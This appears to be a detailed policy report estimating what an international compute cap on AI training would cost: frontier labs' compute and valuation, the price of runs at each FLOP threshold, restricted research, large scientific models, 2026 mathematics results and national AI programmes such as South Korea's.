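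Anthropic still devotes most of its compute to research. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of this served customers. Total research and development spending, including salaries, came to $9.74 billion, which was higher than the budget of any of the seven large drug companies R&D World compared it with.

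Anthropic's compute bill then more than doubled. Sacra puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If at least half still went on research, Anthropic spent about as much on research compute in those three months as OpenAI did in all of 2024. At the shares Denain and Wu found, final runs would account for $0.5–1.1 billion of that research spending. The split may have changed, however. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic blamed its $567 million operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts.

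Net losses are a poor guide to this spending. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes and other financing instruments it had issued. Its operating loss was $1.3 billion, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash. An agreement that ended new training would not save the company $104 billion, and that figure is not evidence that frontier AI loses money anyway.

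### The price of a run at each line

Denain and Wu's formula converts a compute line into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second for Nvidia's H800 and H100 chips at the usual precision. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that training achieves, assumed to be 15% to 35% for pre-training. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours, and a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. At full speed, 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 281,000 chip-hours. At 23% utilisation, near the middle of the range, it takes 1.2 million chip-hours. The run then costs $2.6 million at $2.12 an hour.

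The low end of each range below assumes the lowest price and the best utilisation, and the high end assumes the highest price and the worst utilisation. The last column compares the central cost with Anthropic's average compute spending of $107 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

| Line | Central cost of one run | Range | Anthropic's spending over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $260,000 | $120,000–560,000 | 3½ minutes |
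| 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.6 million | $1.2–5.6 million | 35 minutes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $26 million | $12–56 million | 6 hours |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $260 million | $120–560 million | 2½ days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $2.6 billion | $1.2–5.6 billion | 24 days |

The central cost estimate for a 10²⁴ FLOP run is two and a half times MIRI's estimate of $1 million, but it is still tiny beside a frontier company's research budget. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on research other than final runs would have paid for about 1,700 runs of that size. A line at 10²⁴ could therefore reserve a large part of the experiments as well as the products, whereas a line at 10²⁷ would have reserved none of them.

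MiniMax and Z.ai, by contrast, each spent around $30 million on final training runs in the year studied, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP spread over several models. A line at 10²⁵ FLOP would probably have stopped none of their work, but one at 10²⁴ would have stopped much of it.

Even the largest companies may only now be reaching the highest line. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to research and a tenth of the research spending goes to final training runs, OpenAI will have $2.5 billion for them, enough for about one run of 10²⁷ FLOP. This estimate is rough because it applies ratios from 2024 and 2025 to a year when the budget tripled.

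The dollar values in the table will also drift. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, but rental prices rose by about 30% in the first part of 2026 because supply was tight. The kind of training affects cost even more. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, uses chips inefficiently because the model spends most of its time generating attempts. Denain and Wu give its utilisation as 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs $5.6 million at 10% utilisation and $56 million at 1%. A company that did more of its training this way could spend many times more without crossing the same line, so how much spending a compute limit reserves depends on how companies train.

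### Data centres without new models

The frontier companies are only part of the AI industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 had the combined peak speed of about 16 million H100s. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of that capacity. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image and video generators, and systems such as the one that picks posts for an Instagram feed.

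A later estimate by Epoch AI gives each developer's compute at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

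The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the world total. If chips go into service six months after sale instead of three, only about 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. If all five developers used half their compute for research, as OpenAI did, their research would account for 19% of the world's AI compute, and their final runs, at 10–23% of research, for 2–4%. Companies outside the top five also do research, so the true totals are higher, but they are unlikely to come near the 39% that follows from Kumar and Manning's assumption for a line at 10²⁵.

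Investment is much larger than the research budgets. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. If builders intended the new capacity for the same mix of uses as at the end of 2025, about $190 billion a year of that spending would be for research by the five companies and $20–40 billion for their final runs. Both figures are probably too low for 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than everyone else. In Epoch AI's illustration, two companies that together start with a fifth of the world's compute, and whose compute grows a third faster than the world total, have about 80% of it within five years.

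The capacity already built would probably still earn money under an agreement that allowed inference. If the five developers stopped all research overnight and offered their chips for inference, the supply for other uses would rise by about 23%. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, and at that pace it grows by 23% in ten weeks. Customers would probably take up the extra capacity, given that rental prices were rising in 2026 and Anthropic was paying a premium for $5 billion of short-notice compute in a single quarter. There is also a precedent for moving a large training site to another user, since xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. However, Anthropic could also use the site for training, which a ban would prevent.

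New construction, by contrast, is for demand that does not exist yet. Spread over an assumed five-year life, a trillion dollars of equipment costs $200 billion a year before electricity and staff. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. That revenue would not quite cover the annual cost of one year's investment, let alone the next year's as well. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since part of the equipment serves advertising and other uses that the estimate leaves out.

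You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have not yet adopted existing ones. They estimate that if revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic tripled again to over $300 billion a year and progress then froze in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. If that is right, much of the investment would still pay off, but later. However, a data centre has to earn back its cost fairly quickly, because its chips lose value as better ones appear.

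Anthropic's contracts show how much a company can commit to spending before it knows what demand will be. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's amended prospectus lists $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases over about two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Google's cloud service accounts for $121.3 billion of that. Reports on earlier versions of the prospectus gave totals between $518 billion and about $800 billion, but these may not cover the same contracts.

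Spread evenly over twenty years, $895 billion would be $45 billion a year, a little more than the $39 billion annual rate of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter. The actual payments are unlikely to be so even, and they would depend on income the company has not secured. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave whenever they like, while its own obligations are fixed. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about a sixth of the $895 billion it had promised to pay.

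An agreement could let companies out of such contracts, but then Google, Amazon and other suppliers would be left with the buildings and chips. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres, where it would find it harder to pass the loss on. Stranded investment would therefore rise with each year of delay, and more of it would fall on the companies whose consent the agreement needs.

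### Why market value would fall by more than spending

Anthropic (2026) announced in May 2026 that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. It went public on 19 November, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, the shares rose 17% that day, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion. That valuation comes from a market price, so it is more certain than most of the figures above, but it measures what investors expected rather than what the company has.

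PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) calculated that the company would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 to justify its May valuation. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion, so sales would have to grow five- to sevenfold. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, a $1.75 trillion valuation would require revenue of $630–820 billion, or nine to twelve times the present rate.

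Anthropic plans to get there with better models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the core of the business plan is AI that improves itself, and that the company believes it will lose to rivals without it. The amended prospectus adds that Anthropic may "imminently" reach the point where AI dramatically speeds up its own progress. All the proposed compute lines aim to prevent or delay this kind of development, so an effective agreement would remove the main reason for the valuation as well as some of the spending.

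In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's costs other than research and development were about 44% of revenue. If it stopped all research and kept its third-quarter revenue, the remaining 56% would be a pre-tax profit of about $38 billion a year. A buyer who expected the business to erode might pay ten times that, or $380 billion, and one who expected it to hold steady might pay twenty times, or $750 billion. By this rough calculation, the company's value would fall by $1–1.4 trillion, while it would save about $20 billion a year on research at the first-half rate. The actual profit would be lower because some research spending keeps existing products working and would have to continue.

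The result is most sensitive to how long customers would keep paying for old models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue came from models no more than six months old. This figure is a good guide to what a company would lose by stopping alone, but it overstates the loss if its rivals stop too. Customers moved to the new models because they were available, and if nobody could release a better one, many would presumably keep paying for the models they already use. An existing-model exemption would therefore protect more revenue than the 80% figure suggests.

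Competition from improving models below the line would still gradually reduce the revenue. Price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. PitchBook estimates that a benchmark lead has a half-life of six to twelve months but thinks the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer, which would slow the decline.

The chips, buildings and models would also still exist after a trillion-dollar fall in market value, so the fall would not represent a trillion dollars of lost resources. The estimate also changes with investors' mood. *Fortune* reported that by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price. That rise added around $400 billion to the company's value in two weeks and would add about as much to the estimated cost of an agreement.

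The people who own most of that value would not have the final say on whether Anthropic accepted a limit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that a company controlled by its founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's charter also requires it to weigh shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Its directors could accept a limit that lowered the share price, but the company would still have to pay for the compute it had ordered.

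## Research that would be restricted or delayed

An agreement would also lead to losses for science, few of which appear in company accounts. Governments might ban some AI research. Scientists might be unable to train specialised models, for example of proteins or the weather, that fall in the reserved tier. Everyone might wait longer for discoveries that stronger general-purpose models would have made possible.

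### AI research under a ban

Besides limiting compute, Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of AI research:

- ways of training general-purpose models that would make them much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods of training across scattered sites, or of otherwise getting round the compute limit;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

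An international body would sort restricted AI research into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody could do. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. The ban could later extend beyond today's methods to others, such as brain-inspired AI or genetic algorithms, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a compute limit would fail without it. If better algorithms kept cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP, their approval threshold, in a little over four years. Sixteen H100 chips can do that much computing in about a week. After ten years, the same capability would need less than 2×10¹⁹ FLOP,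 or about two days on a gaming graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. Inspectors would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

This extrapolation is probably too steep under a compute limit, because developers find many of their improvements through large experiments, and the limit would stop some of those. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own. Another such jump could come with little warning, and a different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

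They expect that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. The lower figure comes from the published credits for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 1.5, which together name 2,708 people. After adding companies that don't publish credits, they estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and around a million work for the main chip companies, though most of them do no relevant research.

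The estimate that the ban would affect 5,000 people seems too low. It leaves out university researchers and chip designers, and a rule against teaching and publishing would also affect students who have never worked on a large model. Conference attendance is a better guide to the number of academics affected, although many attendees work on applications that would stay legal.

Teaching and publishing are most of what a university does, so the ban raises an objection from academic freedom. Enforcement would also be intrusive, since governments would interview researchers, track where people who once worked on restricted topics are employed, and place American and Chinese auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions can be fairly narrow, and that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism because it could leave one to ten people in control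 of superintelligence. Their reply would satisfy only readers who already expect superintelligence soon.

The historical precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are mixed. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody produces it, even in a private company. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb. Biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, but their agreement was voluntary, so it is weak support for a ban with criminal penalties. Scher and colleagues also admit that restricting research is hard when private companies already have much of the know-how.

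Supporters of open research can object that outsiders need published methods to check what companies build, and that a better training method for medical images may also work for a general-purpose model. The draft addresses this dual-use problem only through a procedure. A research division of the international body would decide whether a project falls under the restrictions, and researchers could ask it to clarify or move the boundary. Models already released openly would stay in use, because Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to recall them.

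The exceptions are broad on paper. Research on specific applications would remain legal, and the draft encourages it in medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics, much as the 1946 plan left radioactive tracers and small research reactors open. Besides the exemptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles already described, the international body could exempt supervised training runs for safety evaluations and other work that its director considered safe, unless the Executive Council vetoed the exemption. A hospital could still train a model to read scans, but nobody could make a better general-purpose model for it to build on.

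### Scientific models near the lines

Most specialised scientific models are small. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) inventories more than 2,600 of them, with uses from protein structure to materials discovery and weather forecasting. Epoch AI had counted 324 models of all kinds above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. Even if all of these had been scientific models, they would have equalled only about an eighth of the inventory, and many were general language models.

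A few biological models are much larger. EvolutionaryScale, the company that built the protein model ESM3, puts its training compute at 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP. For models of this type, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of data tokens

where a parameter is one of the model's adjustable numbers and a token is one small piece of data. Evo 2, a model of DNA from the non-profit Arc Institute, has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which gives 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP.

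For other models, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time gives an upper limit on training compute. Google DeepMind trained the weather model GraphCast on 32 chips for about four weeks. Each chip can perform at most 2.75×10¹⁴ operations per second, so training used at most 2.1×10²² FLOP. The same method gives at most 7.5×10²¹ FLOP for AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures.

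| Model | Field | Training compute | Position under Scher and colleagues' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structure | At most 7.5×10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | At most 2.1×10²² FLOP | Close to the approval threshold |
| ESM3 (2024) | Proteins | 1.07×10²⁴ FLOP | Just above the ban |
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP | Above the ban |

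All four models are below 10²⁵ FLOP, though newer scientific models may be larger. Few compute figures for materials models are public. Most networks that predict a crystal's energy have millions of parameters rather than billions, so they probably fall well below 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developers of models like ESM3 and Evo 2 could apply for an exception, but they might not get one. A model that can design DNA might also help somebody design a pathogen, so Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

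Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal but slow to arrange. The scientists would have to show inspectors all their code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The draft limits what inspectors may copy, but a hospital might still hesitate to show them patient records. The run could also use only techniques on an approved list. Evo 2 used a new architecture instead of the standard transformer, so that architecture would first have had to be added to the list, and developing it might have counted as restricted research.

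University laboratories would run into the approval threshold much more often than the ban. At the training prices used earlier, 10²² FLOP costs only about $26,000. The US National Institutes of Health has long capped its simplest grant budgets at $250,000 a year in direct costs, which would pay for roughly one run of 10²³ FLOP and leave nothing for salaries. Scher and colleagues would allow a laboratory at most sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, and a cluster of that size needs two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Academics with industrial partners or time on a national supercomputer can go further, as the Arc Institute did with Nvidia's help.

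### Which models solved the mathematics problems of 2026

The best recent evidence on discoveries from stronger general-purpose models comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

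Most of the famous results came from models that the public could not use at the time. In May, an unreleased model disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed, with results from another model, Astra, which was released about five weeks later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In October, OpenAI credited a further 372 results to an unreleased internal model, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis working with internal Claude models.

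Public models have also solved well-known problems. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a review of public data up to August, lists two examples. Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, and Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a problem from a list kept by the mathematician Ben Green.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Model | Public at the time? |
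|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance conjecture disproved | May | OpenAI internal model | No |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved | July | Claude Fable | Yes |
| Green's Problem 44 settled | By August | GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes |
| Ten results in mathematics and computer science | August | Astra | No, but released in September |
| 372 open problems solved or advanced | October | OpenAI internal model | No |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | November | Claude internal models | No |

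Scher and colleagues' draft exempts models based on when they were created, so OpenAI and Anthropic could keep using their existing unreleased models and could release them. If negotiators exempted only models on public sale, the companies would lose the systems behind most of the results in the table. They would also have a reason to rush releases before the agreement took effect.

Under the broader exemption, the existing models could still produce much new mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each of the 372 October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model solved or advanced around 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. A stronger model would have been needed for at most the other 3,600 or so problems, because the same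 model would solve some of them with more attempts.

Work on the Riemann hypothesis advanced a great deal within weeks, but it is hard to say why. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, all have real part exactly ½. In October, OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. The internal Claude models proved the full hypothesis on 20 November. An agreement that froze training in early October might have left the 7/8 result as the best one for years. But OpenAI said that result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more computing than the others. If extra computing on existing models accounts for much of the progress, a limit on training would delay research less than the dates suggest.

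### What a delay would cost

A count of solved problems cannot tell a government what a delay would cost. Suppose that without an agreement, discovery *i* would produce benefits worth vᵢ a year once in use, and that the agreement postpones its use by dᵢ years. Ignoring interest, the loss is about

v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ

A count gives only n, the number of terms.

The yearly values differ enormously and are often unknown. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 October results. He also thinks that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands mathematics, because new ideas eventually help the rest of science and technology once people understand them. If both points are right, v is close to zero for some years and possibly very large later.

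Software security has a similar problem, even though its discoveries are immediately useful. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found that reports of new vulnerabilities rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been exploited rose only 10%. Some of the extra discoveries presumably matter little, though attackers may not have used them yet.

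Counts of solved problems also depend on record-keeping. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 entries on the main website for Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but some of those problems had been solved years earlier and someone had only just found the existing proof.

For the other sciences, the most direct evidence on the use of AI comes from Codreanu and colleagues, who surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. On average, the researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Many also said they spent a lot of time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up analysis and writing, experiments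 and checking become the bottleneck.

Exempting existing models would preserve those seven hours. A ban would still take away any further time that better models would have saved, which the survey didn't measure. Current use is also a poor guide to that loss. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude, and Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that scientists used the model most for tasks it already did well, and less for the problems they considered hardest. A stronger model might help most with those hard problems.

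Self-reported hours are also weak evidence, because people have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI, and they tend to misjudge it. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that AI cut the effort of reproducing computer experiments four- to sixfold, but warns that its baselines came from the researchers' recollections and that a defensible figure would need a controlled study. Forecasts are even weaker evidence. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the figure came from a hypothetical question put to 250 people, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out. The companies that sell the models also employed most of the researchers behind these studies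 and paid for some of the work.

The testing bottleneck affects the other half of each term, the length of the delay. If a laboratory already has more promising hypotheses than it can test, getting another one a year later may delay nothing. And if experiments and trials that AI cannot shorten take up half the time from an idea to a working drug, a model that did everything else instantly would only halve the total. Stanford HAI reports that experimental validation remains expensive and slow. Mathematics is an exception. As *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains, a computer can check a formal proof easily, so a stronger model leads to finished results almost at once. Judging by the speed of the 2026 results would therefore probably overstate what biology or materials science would lose in the same period.

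The argument has limits, because a better model might also choose better hypotheses. If one experiment in ten now succeeds and a stronger model raised that to one in five, the same laboratories would make twice as many discoveries from the same number of experiments. The testing bottleneck also matters less the longer a ban lasts. During a pause of a year or two, many laboratories could work through the hypotheses they already have. *A Narrow Path* proposes twenty years, which would give laboratories time to clear that backlog and automate more of their experiments. The lack of better models might then become the main constraint.

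## National AI programmes and the lines they would cross

Governments would also lose the freedom to train their own frontier models. Many are spending money to depend less on foreign AI, an aim known as sovereign AI. *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, up from 16 countries in 2023, excluding the United States and China. Few of these projects have come near the higher lines, so most of these governments would lose a future option rather than current work.

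### Where the large models come from

Stanford HAI attributes 50 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea. France, Britain, Canada and Hong Kong produced one each.

Training compute is more concentrated by country than the number of models is. The table below groups Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the developer's home country. The last two columns add up the compute estimates, which exist for 25 of the models.

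| Developer's country | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total estimated training compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP | 90% |
| China | 4 | 8.4×10²⁵ FLOP | 7% |
| France | 2 | 3.2×10²⁵ FLOP | 3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1×10²⁵ FLOP | 1% |

Grok-3 makes up 37% of the total, so the exact shares don't mean much. The American share is probably too low, because the eight models without an estimate are all American, and so is Grok 4, which came out just after the list ends. The table counts Google DeepMind's models as American, although the company began in London. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds the same pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026, where the United States and China have nearly all the estimated training compute.

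AI chips are less concentrated. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. CNAS gives a combined figure of 90%, but it relies on a June 2025 Epoch AI estimate whose data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. On the newer estimate, other countries host about 18% of the compute, yet their developers account for less than 4% of the training compute in the table. Most of the chips there presumably run finished models, train small ones or belong to American cloud companies. A government could switch some of them to training even if nobody in the country has trained a large model.

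Epoch AI has identified no Chinese model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but China appears to have the hardware to train one. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a single Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips. At the 23% utilisation assumed earlier, it would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about nine weeks, or longer if Huawei's chips fall short of their rated speed, as Epoch AI warns they may. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim Cunningham examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

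A line at 10²⁶ would therefore affect the two leading countries very unequally. American companies would have to stop work they are doing now, while Chinese companies would mostly lose the chance to follow them. A line at 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ would stop current work in both countries.

### Nine programmes and four lines

For models without a published compute estimate, the formula from the previous section gives a rough figure. A.X K1, which a group led by SK Telecom built for the South Korean government's programme, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some of the parameters work on each token. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, so training took

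6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2×10²⁴ FLOP

The hardware agrees with this. The developers used between 1,024 and 1,536 H200 chips for about 73 days, which would put utilisation at 21–31%.

The same formula gives 3.8×10²⁴ FLOP for the United Arab Emirates' Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. It gives 2.2×10²⁴ FLOP for Japan's LLM-jp-3 172B, which was trained on 2.1 trillion tokens. Both countries may have trained larger models since.

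The last column of the next table shows the highest line that announced hardware could cross in six months if all the chips at one site worked on a single run at 23% utilisation. For sites described only by their power supply, the calculation uses the ratio of computing capacity to power at the Anthropic–Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, which, according to Epoch AI, has the capacity of 700,000 H100s and 1.1 gigawatts of power.

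Most of the commitments come from *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what smaller countries can achieve. The South Korean budget comes from *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026).

| Programme | Latest public commitment | Largest known domestic run | Lines already crossed | Highest line within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly private: $286 billion invested in 2025 | Grok 4, about 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶; probably 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
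| China | Huawei's Horinger site: $6.4 billion, projected to reach $13.3 billion by early 2028 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6×10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| European Union | InvestAI: target of €200 billion, including four or five gigafactories | Mistral Large 2 (France), 2.1×10²⁵ | 10²⁴, 10²⁵ | 10²⁶; 10²⁷ with newer chips |
| United Kingdom | £2 billion for public computing; £1.1 billion hardware plan | Unclear, leaving out Google DeepMind | Unclear | 10²⁵ |
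| Japan | No single total; with the UAE, nearly two-thirds of the funds CNAS tracks | LLM-jp-3 172B or larger, at least 2.2×10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | Unclear |
| South Korea | 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) for 2027, plus 4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) for a frontier model | A.X K1 or larger, at least 2×10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| India | 11 projects, including the Sarvam and Param2 models | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
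| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion since early 2024; plan for a 5-gigawatt campus | Falcon-180B or larger, at least 3.8×10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for HUMAIN, a state-backed company | Aramco Metabrain, 1.1×10²⁵ | 10²⁴; probably 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |

The entry of 10²⁷ for the United States depends on an outside estimate. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest American models of 2026 at about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP and projects 2×10²⁸ for 2028. The most likely example for 2026 is Anthropic's Mythos 5, for which Anthropic has not published a figure.

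A European gigafactory would hold about 100,000 processors. If these were H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take seven weeks and one of 10²⁷ about 17 months. Chips three times as fast would cut the longer run to under six months. Britain's public AI capacity is much smaller, at about 21×10¹⁸ operations per second. Taken at face value, this capacity could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than a month and one of 10²⁶ in eight months if all of it were used. The real times would be longer, because such figures usually assume low-precision arithmetic.

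### South Korea's two tracks

South Korea is a useful test case because it has published unusually detailed plans. Its science ministry began with a competition to develop a national foundation model, meaning a general model that others can adapt. Money Today (2026) reported in August that the ministry was considering a major restructuring because Korean models were so far behind the global frontier. Each of the three remaining teams was to receive about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, leased for around 40 billion won ($30 million), according to Edaily. If a B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, each team could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about three weeks but would need seven months for 10²⁵.

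The ministry then announced a much larger second project, to start in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, and 800 billion won on training data. Participating companies must match the public money. If each chip is four times as fast as an H100, the cluster could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take three and a half years. Training at lower precision would shorten both runs.

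The choice of line would decide which of these projects survives:

- At 10²⁴, both would have to stop.
- At 10²⁵, the three teams could keep working at their present scale, but the new cluster would lose most of its purpose.
- At 10²⁶, the new project could go ahead with runs slightly smaller than its hardware allows.
- At 10²⁷, South Korea would give up nothing it has so far planned.

The two projects may also change before then. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that it is still unclear how the government will divide the work between them.

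### What a low line would stop

CNAS tracks about 63 national model projects. At least 25 adapt an existing open-weight model, most often Meta's Llama, to local languages and data. Another 21 train a model from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. All of these lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 4.2×10²⁴ FLOP, and training one with 7 billion parameters on the same data takes a tenth of that. A line at 10²⁴ FLOP would fall between the two. Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, took 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP and would be above the line. CNAS reports that the canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Under the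 agreement Scher and colleagues propose, Ticino could keep using the model, but Switzerland could not train a successor of the same size without an exemption.

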